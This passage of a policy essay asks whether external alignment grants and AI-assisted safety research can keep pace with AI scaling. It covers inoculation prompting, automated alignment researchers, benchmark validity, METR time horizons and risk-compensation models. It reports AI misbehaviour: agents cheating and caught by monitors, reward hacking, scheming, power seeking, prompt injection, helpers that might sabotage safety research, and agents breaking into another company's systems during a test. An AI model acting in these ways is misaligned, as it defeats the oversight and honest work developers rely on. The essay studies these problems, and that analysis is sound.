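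Outside researchers serve as the hedge that OpenAI wants, and they can criticise a company's safety claims without having a product to defend. But they are badly placed to find out whether a method still works on the newest and largest model, or whether that model has a new problem.

### Inoculation prompting, a method that a developer adopted

Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a set of examples, and the model can learn more from them than anyone intended. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to express hostile views in unrelated conversations, a side effect usually called emergent misalignment.

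Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a simple way to reduce how much fine-tuning on bad examples changes a model's general character. They added an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," and left it out when they tested the model. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change more broadly.

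To illustrate the idea in a toy experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The "malicious" instruction also greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on three sets of examples, one of which expressed only eccentric tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

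The researchers worked at University College London, McGill University, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, so they needed no special access. Anthropic later tested the method against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. An instruction that openly invited cheating prevented wider misalignment but taught the model to cheat more. A milder instruction, which said only that the task was unusual and consisted of making the grading script pass, prevented the misalignment just as well. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude.

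This is good evidence that outsiders can produce something a developer uses, but weaker evidence for P2. Researchers publishing on Anthropic's alignment blog studied the same technique at the same time, and Anthropic credits Tan and colleagues with proposing its name. Anthropic would probably have had the method without the outsiders' work. The paper also doesn't show that a developer's grant paid for that work.

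*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, which describes an attempt to repeat seven experiments from the two papers, also raises some doubt about how well the technique works. A model may simply learn to tie the bad behaviour to the added instruction, so that almost any instruction would seem to help once the tester removes it. But in Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, a similar-looking instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't help, which counts against this explanation in that experiment. The replication doesn't settle the matter either, because it used weaker models and a single run for each data point.

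In September 2025, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In a joint study, the developer already has a stake in the results and can apply them to its own models, which removes two of the obstacles that grantees face. But a joint study is a poor model for a grant to an economist at Yale, who has no partner inside the company.

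### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research themselves, grants for people may matter less. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. (A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule.)

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
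|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
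| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator scored it. The agents could read one another's results before trying again.

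The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a benchmark had closed half of its gap to 100%. The researchers combined several benchmarks for each failure so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's score on every one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

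The agents found improvements for all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Their leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts became a reported method.

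For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic illustrated this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

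The comparison also favoured the agents, because they could test and revise their ideas, while the people submitted one idea and never saw how it did. The agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck pushed it up. Anthropic acknowledged this, and regards the result less as a direct comparison than as support for dividing the work, with AI finding promising methods and people refining them. The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the findings better.

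In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The test covered only the same ten failures, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains in their study would persist after extensive further training on other tasks. Chen could run the experiment because he did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, with a co-author on Anthropic's staff, but an outsider with only API credits could not have run it.

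### Computing power, access and salaries

Chen and colleagues estimate that one agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. On the four failures where some human idea had scored above zero without damaging the model, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best such idea. Five agents working that long cost about $172, excluding chips, while one person working the full eight hours cost $1,200. In 30 runs of each kind, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

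On this evidence, a funder who wants better scores on existing benchmarks should probably pay for computing power. But people chose the failures and the benchmarks, and the agents relied heavily on published research. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That was a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If more runs confirm the drop, published work from outside the companies could affect what developers do even when no employee reads it.

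The case for paying people is stronger where nobody has a reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system was trying to sabotage the work. Much of alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. If the errors went unnoticed, the developer would be confident in a system it had failed to align, and running more agents against the same benchmarks would not fix that.

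People inside the companies also feel the shortage of researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they automated some of the work because they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Resolution plans to spend on both people and automation. Its researchers want computing power for AI-assisted theory and for small and medium-sized experiments, but don't plan any large training runs.

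Grants can pay for salaries and, up to a point, computing power, but outside researchers can use an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. If the developer refuses, a larger grant won't make experiments on that model possible.

### Why progress is hard to measure

If a grantee's method raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, the model may be safer, but the score might have risen anyway with the next, larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often the second explanation was plausible. It uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

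They first collected dozens of models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the scores varied as much as possible between models. For the 26 models trained for conversation, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

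| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Questions about social groups where the text settles the answer | 76.8% |
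| BBQ, ambiguous | The same kind of question where it doesn't | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the first five benchmarks in the table were about as strongly correlated with general ability. A grant that raised scores on one of those five may have paid for an improvement that scaling would soon have produced anyway. The last three benchmarks show that safety scores did not always rise with general ability, and more capable models were more sycophantic.

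These figures describe models that are more than two years old. Even when the correlation is high, an improvement can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is more truthful. The problem also mainly affects comparisons between different models. The agents' gains in Anthropic's study come from comparing the same model before and after training, so a larger model can't explain them.

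Later studies have found that safety benchmarks often disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and found that safety benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly on how the models ranked. A method that reduces bias on one test may therefore do little on another, and a funder who sees only the first result won't know whether the improvement carries over.

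*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined tests for AI agents, which act through software tools instead of only answering questions. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model must decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The apparent link with capability also depended on the measure. The correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when correct answers on both safe and unsafe records were counted, but 0.16 when only correct answers on safe records were.

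*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), however, reports that 37 alignment behaviours tested within a single framework share a common underlying factor. The single framework may explain the different result. Desai and colleagues found that tests with a similar format sometimes agree more closely than tests of the same concept, so part of the common factor could come from how the questions are asked and scored.

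One of these findings has been available to developers since 2024. Ren and colleagues warned that the disambiguated version of BBQ mostly tracks capability, and criticised Google DeepMind for presenting it as a safety measure. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was often the only bias result companies reported for new commercial models, and that it tracked results on reasoning tests more closely than results on other bias tests. The two papers' measures aren't quite the same, and companies may use better ones privately. Still, several developers seem not to have acted on a relevant result that outsiders produced cheaply and without special access.

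### Whether the work would have happened anyway

P2 also requires the funding to support work that would not otherwise have happened. If The Alignment Project ranked its proposals, the dozen or so that OpenAI's money made possible were the lowest-ranked of those funded. That may not matter much, since review panels are often poor at telling the tenth-best proposal from the fiftieth.

Some of those researchers could have applied elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, which also backs The Alignment Project, invited proposals for technical research on understanding and controlling risks from frontier AI, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*. Funding could reach $5 million or more, and applications were due in May 2026, three months after OpenAI's grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes another outside research group with several funders. Resolution expects much more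 money to come through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public.

Other funders exist, but they might not have supported these grantees, and nobody appears to have studied what the grantees would have done without the grants. Some would probably have stayed in research but worked on something else. An established economist, for example, can usually find funding for economics, so the effect of the grant is that she spends two years on AI instead, which is a real gain for the field of alignment.

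More research may still not produce another method, as inoculation prompting shows. When several groups are close to the same idea, funding one of them brings the result forward by a few months at most. Such overlap is less likely for the unusual theoretical projects that OpenAI says it wants to support. That is a good reason to fund them, although they are also the furthest from practical use.

Suppose that half of OpenAI's dozen projects would not have happened without the grant, that one in six of those produces a usable method, and that developers adopt half of the usable methods. The expected number of adopted methods is then 12 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2, or 0.5. This estimate is rough because all three fractions are guesses. One very good method could also be worth far more than the grant. The adoption rate would be much easier to estimate if developers reported which outside methods they had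 adopted.

Other funders can replace a developer's money much more easily than they can replace access to its models. If OpenAI wanted its support to add as much as possible to what other funders can provide, it could give some outside researchers the internal access that its fellowship doesn't include. It may have good reasons not to, such as the risk that someone steals or leaks a model.

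## Whether alignment research can keep up with the pace of scaling

P3 is the claim that safety methods arrive before the systems that need them. P3 can be false even if a developer spends more on alignment every year, because each generation of models may need more alignment work than the last. Suppose today's models pose 100 problems and researchers have solved 60. With a larger budget, they solve another 30 within a year, but by then the models pose 150 in total. The number of unsolved problems has risen from 40 to 60.

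Nobody can count alignment problems like this, so developers usually report effort instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how the company uses AI in its own research, reports that recorded work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September 2026. The growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. That is a large increase, but whether it was large enough depends on how much harder the work became over the same eight months.

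### How fast capability is growing

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely cited measure. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

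Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *k* sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model itself usually takes less time, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

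In January METR (2026) recalculated the trend with more tasks. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's figure of about four months falls between the last two. An early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had one of 320 minutes.

The values for newer models are much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the four-month pace. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks and to the newest models already passing most of the test. Cotra added that people have often guessed how long the longest tasks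 take instead of timing them. In the January version of the test, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

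Doublings of the time horizon also may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the early doublings were easy, recent doublings at the same pace represent more progress, so the finding doesn't mean that progress is slower than it looks.

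Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, which show agents managing much shorter tasks than METR's trend would predict. The data also show OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability growing far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on that trend. OpenAI's figures partly support him. In October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is well short of a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks.

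But those agents are improving quickly too. In March they completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, so at that modest level of reliability, their time horizon at least doubled in seven months. Naam makes a good case that capability is lower than METR's chart suggests, but P3 depends more on how fast capability grows, and even his evidence doesn't show that it has stopped growing.

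A second measure uses benchmark scores instead of human completion times. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version that includes models it hasn't released. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining this and other internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the change. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

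Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Even at the low figure, capability is growing faster than it did when most current alignment grants began.

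### What a doubling time does to a research project

A researcher who starts a project on today's models will finish it after newer ones have been released. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold (2^3) during a 12-month project and 512-fold (2^9) during a 36-month project. The table compares this growth with growth under METR's slowest and fastest estimates. The seven-month column covers the time from The Alignment Project's launch in July 2025 to its first awards in February 2026.

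| Doubling time | Growth in 7 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 48 times |
| Four months | 3.4 times | 8 times | 512 times |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 5.3 times | 17 times | About 5,000 times |

At the four-month pace, 1.75 doublings occurred in the seven months before the fund's grantees received any money. That wait is short for a public research fund that runs an open competition, but a funder that already knows whom to support can avoid most of it, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

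The 36-month column shows how little anyone can predict about the end of a long grant. If the horizon is 16 hours now, 8-fold growth would take it to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, and 512-fold growth would take it to four working years. The trend might well break before then, and the slowest and fastest rows differ by more than a hundredfold.

A model that can do tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. METR measures task length using self-contained tasks with clear success criteria, and agents do worse on messier work. The danger also depends on what a model tends to do, what systems it can reach and who is watching it. Some safety methods will still work after task length doubles three times, and others may fail after one doubling.

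Longer tasks can still make supervision harder. A programmer can read everything an agent did on a two-hour job, but nobody will read four years of work line by line. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the rate of progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He is probably right that the two are linked, but no one knows how much a given amount of progress increases the risks.

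### What money can speed up

METR's distinction between kinds of long task also applies to research. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems isn't a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do it in an hour. Debugging a complicated system may really be a long task, because each repair exposes a fault that nobody could have understood until then.

Plenty of alignment work can be done in parallel, like the maths problems. A funder can pay ten teams to look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, or to test a known method on ten models, and get the results in roughly a tenth of the time one team would need. Anthropic's automated researchers also worked in parallel.

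Other work has to be done in sequence. A theorist can't extend a proof that doesn't exist yet. A doctoral student who starts this autumn will probably finish around 2030, however large the grant. Sam Bowman warned in *The Checklist* that developing a good test for dangerous capabilities takes many iterations, so he wanted Anthropic to have strong tests for each level of risk by the time its models reached the level below. He also expected the strictest safeguards to need long lead times.

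Researchers can't experiment on the next model until a developer has trained it, and its successor may follow soon after. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A halt to scaling would also delay these experiments, so researchers who need the larger model would gain less than a year from a year's delay.

A simple formula shows how much a larger budget can help. Suppose a research programme would take *T* months at its present budget, and a share *s* of that time goes on steps that nobody can run side by side. If the budget grows *b* times, the programme takes:

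*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*b*)

Computer scientists use the same arithmetic, under the name Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors. For a 36-month programme it gives these results:

| Serial share of the work | Present budget | Double the budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36 months | 22.5 months | 11.7 months |
| 50% | 36 months | 27 months | 19.8 months |
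| 75% | 36 months | 31.5 months | 27.9 months |

Suppose the systems that need these methods arrive in 24 months. Doubling the budget gets the work done in time only if no more than a third of it is serial. If the deadline moves back a year, to 36 months, the programme finishes on time at its present budget, however much of the work is serial.

The comparison assumes that researchers can use the extra year and that doubling funding doubles the amount of parallel work. The second assumption is optimistic, given the field's shortage of experienced researchers. But doubling The Alignment Project would cost £27 million, while delaying the frontier by a year would cost developers billions in revenue and deprive the public of any benefits from the newer models during that time. Extra funding can therefore be well worth the money even if it helps alignment research less than a delay would.

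Money also buys more attempts. If ten independent projects each have a 5% chance of a breakthrough before the deadline, the chance of at least one is 40%. With twenty projects, it rises to 64%. If an extra year doubled each project's chance to 10%, ten projects would have a 65% chance of at least one breakthrough. But if the breakthrough takes at least 30 months of serial work and the deadline is 24 months away, twenty projects are no better than ten.

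### Whether AI can do the research in time

Defenders of continued development have a good reply, which is that better models speed up safety research too. A funder can't pay a mathematician to think three times as fast, but an AI system that writes and tests code several times faster than a person shortens each step of the research, including steps that must be done in sequence.

Bowman built his plan for Anthropic around using AI to speed up safety work. He called one stage "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", and expected that if adequate safeguards for superhuman models were ready in time, it would probably be because AI had sped up the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is also hopeful, though guardedly. He writes in the subtitle of his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that "we have a real shot" but that "there are a lot of ways we can fail". In *AI for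 AI safety*, published a month earlier, he urged people to try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem.

AI labour can rescue P3 only if it speeds up safety research at least as much as capability research. Suppose it makes capability research twice as fast, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, and safety research only one and a half times as fast. A safety project that used to take 12 months now takes eight, but by the time it finishes, capability has advanced as far as it used to in 16 months, rather than 12.

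No one has measured how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole, but there are reasons to expect capability work to benefit more. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Many goals in capability research can be checked this way, such as faster code or a higher test score. METR's November tests included asking models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of safety research, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the theory that The Alignment Project funds requires similar judgment.

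OpenAI's experience is more mixed. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run models for users, although code is fairly easy to test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents struggle to plan experiments and often hand in work that looks finished but needs substantial correction. These weaknesses also hold back capability research, and Anthropic's automated researchers did very well on alignment failures that existing benchmarks could measure.

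Whether AI can speed up a piece of research seems to depend more on whether someone can tell a good result from a bad one than on whether the research concerns capability or safety. P3 is fairly plausible for failures that already have a good test, such as sycophancy, but much less plausible for those that don't, such as a model hiding its aims.

### Whether developers can trust the helpers

A misaligned AI system could also do the research badly on purpose, or leave a flaw in the model it is helping to build. Developers therefore need some alignment methods before they can safely hand over the rest of the work, so P3 applies again with an earlier deadline.

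Bowman answered that the helpers don't have to be perfect. Developers could tolerate some misalignment in systems that don't make the highest-stakes decisions, because people would probably catch bad behaviour before it became a catastrophe. He also wanted safeguards, such as automated monitoring and human spot checks, that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it. This standard is much easier to meet than perfection. A company can similarly get useful work from an employee it doesn't fully trust if it checks the work and limits the employee's access.

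The checks take time, though, and Rodriguez points out that each faster round of development leaves less time to make sure a model is safe before it helps to build the next. Bowman himself thought the period in which AI usefully helps with safety might end abruptly. Some of that period has already passed if METR is right that AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. People there still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

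Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A company can't easily make that call and also rely on P3, at least at the current pace.

### Gradual deployment and theory that lasts

OpenAI also answers the timing problem with iterative deployment, its policy of releasing models in small steps so that faults appear early. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this policy, because it exposed a serious fault in a system well short of superhuman, and OpenAI moved researchers to safety work afterwards. A company that had trained in secret for five years and then released one enormous model would not have had that warning.

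Funding external alignment research can justify continued development only if developers repair a fault before they build the next few models. If a new model arrives every three months and a repair takes two months, the company can keep up. If the repair takes a year, the fault will carry over into four more models, each more capable than the last. A developer can wait for the repair before building more models, but then people are safe because it waited.

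The public also learns less from gradual deployment when a company keeps its best models internal. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by the time of METR's report. Its own staff could find faults in them, but millions of users and independent researchers could not. Outside testers have trouble keeping up even with public models. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's horizon, and in August its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon measurement. Users and testers may also miss a fault that a model has learned to hide.

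The remaining reply is that some research doesn't go out of date. A proof about when one AI system can reliably check another still holds when a new model comes out. This is probably the best case for outside grants on P3. A three-year project on the theory of oversight might apply to every later model, whereas one that tries to fix a quirk of a single current model is likely to be useless by the time it ends.

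Practical methods can also remain useful for newer models. Inoculation prompting worked on GPT-4.1, and Anthropic later used it to train newer versions of Claude. A theorem covers a future model only if the model meets the theorem's assumptions, and somebody still has to turn it into a training method. If that takes two years of serial work and the proof arrives one year before the system that needs it, the method will be ready a year after the system.

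## Whether better safety methods lead developers to take more risk

A safety method can arrive in time and work as intended without making anyone safer, because developers may respond to the reduced danger by taking more risk. This is called *risk compensation*. Suppose a developer releases a model only if the chance that it causes a disaster is below 5%. If a new method halves the danger of every model, the developer can release a more powerful one that it would otherwise have held back, and the chance of disaster rises back towards 5%. Risk compensation is one of the side effects that a defender of P4 has to subtract from the benefit of the grants.

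Economists have argued about the same behaviour in drivers since at least 1975, when Sam Peltzman claimed that compulsory safety features in American cars had saved no lives overall because drivers took more risks. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wider use of seat belts saved lives, and they found no sign that drivers who wore belts put other people in more danger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of measures like seat belts and bicycle helmets but doesn't eliminate it.

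AI developers may respond to better safety methods by taking more extra risk than drivers do. A driver who takes a bend too fast is likely to get hurt, whereas most of the people a developer puts at risk have nothing to do with the company. Developers can also lose revenue to faster competitors, a pressure drivers don't usually face.

### One developer without rivals

A small model shows when risk compensation cancels a safety gain. A developer chooses the capability *c* of its next system, which is worth *V*(*c*) to it. A catastrophe would cost the developer *L* and happens with probability *r*, so it picks *c* to maximise:

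*V*(*c*) − *L* × *r*, where *r* = *c*/*k*

Here *k* is the stock of safety knowledge. At any given capability, doubling *k* halves the risk. One more unit of capability adds 1/*k* to the risk and so costs the developer *L*/*k*. It keeps adding capability until the next unit is worth exactly that much, which means *V*′(*c*) = *L*/*k*. What happens next depends on the shape of *V*:

- If *V* = *a* ln *c*, then *a*/*c* = *L*/*k*. This gives *c* = *ak*/*L* and *r* = *a*/*L*. Safety knowledge has dropped out of the formula for risk, so doubling it changes nothing.
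- If *V* = *a*√*c*, then *a*/(2√*c*) = *L*/*k*. This gives *c* = *a*²*k*²/(4*L*²) and *r* = *a*²*k*/(4*L*²), so doubling *k* doubles the risk.
- If *V* = −*a*/*c*, then *a*/*c*² = *L*/*k*. This gives *c* = √(*ak*/*L*) and *r* = √(*a*/(*Lk*)), so doubling *k* cuts the risk by about 29%.
- If something else, such as a shortage of chips, holds capability at a fixed level *C*, then *r* = *C*/*k* and doubling *k* halves the risk.

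In the table, safety knowledge doubles from 100 to 200, *L* is 20, and *a* is set so that the developer always starts with a capability of 5 and a risk of 5%. If the developer kept its capability at 5, the risk would fall to 2.5%.

| Value of capability | Capability afterwards | Risk afterwards | Share of the safety gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*√*c* | 20 | 10% | 300% |
| *a* ln *c* | 10 | 5% | 100% |
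| −*a*/*c* | 7.1 | 3.5% | 41% |
| Capability capped at 5 | 5 | 2.5% | 0% |

The model holds only while *r* is below 1, because *r* is a probability. In the square-root case, a fifth doubling of *k* would give an impossible risk of 160%.

The effect of safety research on risk therefore depends on what limits capability. If only fear of catastrophe holds the developer back, the research weakens that restraint, and risk falls only if the returns to extra capability diminish quickly. If chips, money or technical difficulty hold it back, the research has its full effect in reducing risk. A company that already buys every chip it can get may be close to this second case when it trains a model. But it also decides how widely to release the model and how much to let it do unsupervised, and chips limit those decisions less.

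In the earlier example, the grants cut the risk from 6% to 5%. If the developer took enough extra risk to offset 41% of that reduction, the risk would be about 5.4%, compared with 4% if it had stopped development.

*L* is only the developer's own loss, which may be far smaller than everyone else's. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call one result the "dangerous valley". Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a system and would lose 100 in a disaster, so it releases the system if the chance of disaster is below 10%. Society gains 20 and would lose 1,000, so release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 2%. If research cuts the chance from 15% to 5%, the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld, and society takes on an expected loss of 50 for a gain of 20. If more research cuts the chance to 1%, release is worthwhile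 for both. A grant that makes the risk low enough for the developer but not for society can therefore be worse than no grant, unless someone other than the developer decides on the release.

### What changes when developers compete

*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, adds competition between firms. According to Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager to build a web app of the model, a firm that accepts more risk can expect a more capable system if it avoids disaster. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but firms then move to riskier systems to beat each other, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

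The exception is a firm at its "performance boundary", where further performance would be prohibitively expensive. Such a firm can't respond to better safety methods by increasing performance, so any safety improvement lowers the risk. Careless firms are the most likely to be at this boundary already, since they have pushed performance as far as it will go. Safety research may therefore help most when developers are careless, and only large improvements are sure to help when they are fairly careful.

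Total risk can even rise in the model, as in the square-root case, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research pushes the performance boundary outwards, which would bring back some risk compensation.

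*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an older and simpler model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

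They looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team sets *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five. If *μ* and *e* are both 1 but each team knows its own capability, the chance for two teams rises from 50% to 67%.

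Armstrong and colleagues didn't include safety research in their model, but it is easy to add, and the result depends on what the research does. Suppose it halves how much precautions slow a team down, so that a team's score is *c* − *s*/2. This has the same effect as doubling *μ*. Two teams at full enmity would then take every precaution, and the risk would fall from 50% to zero.

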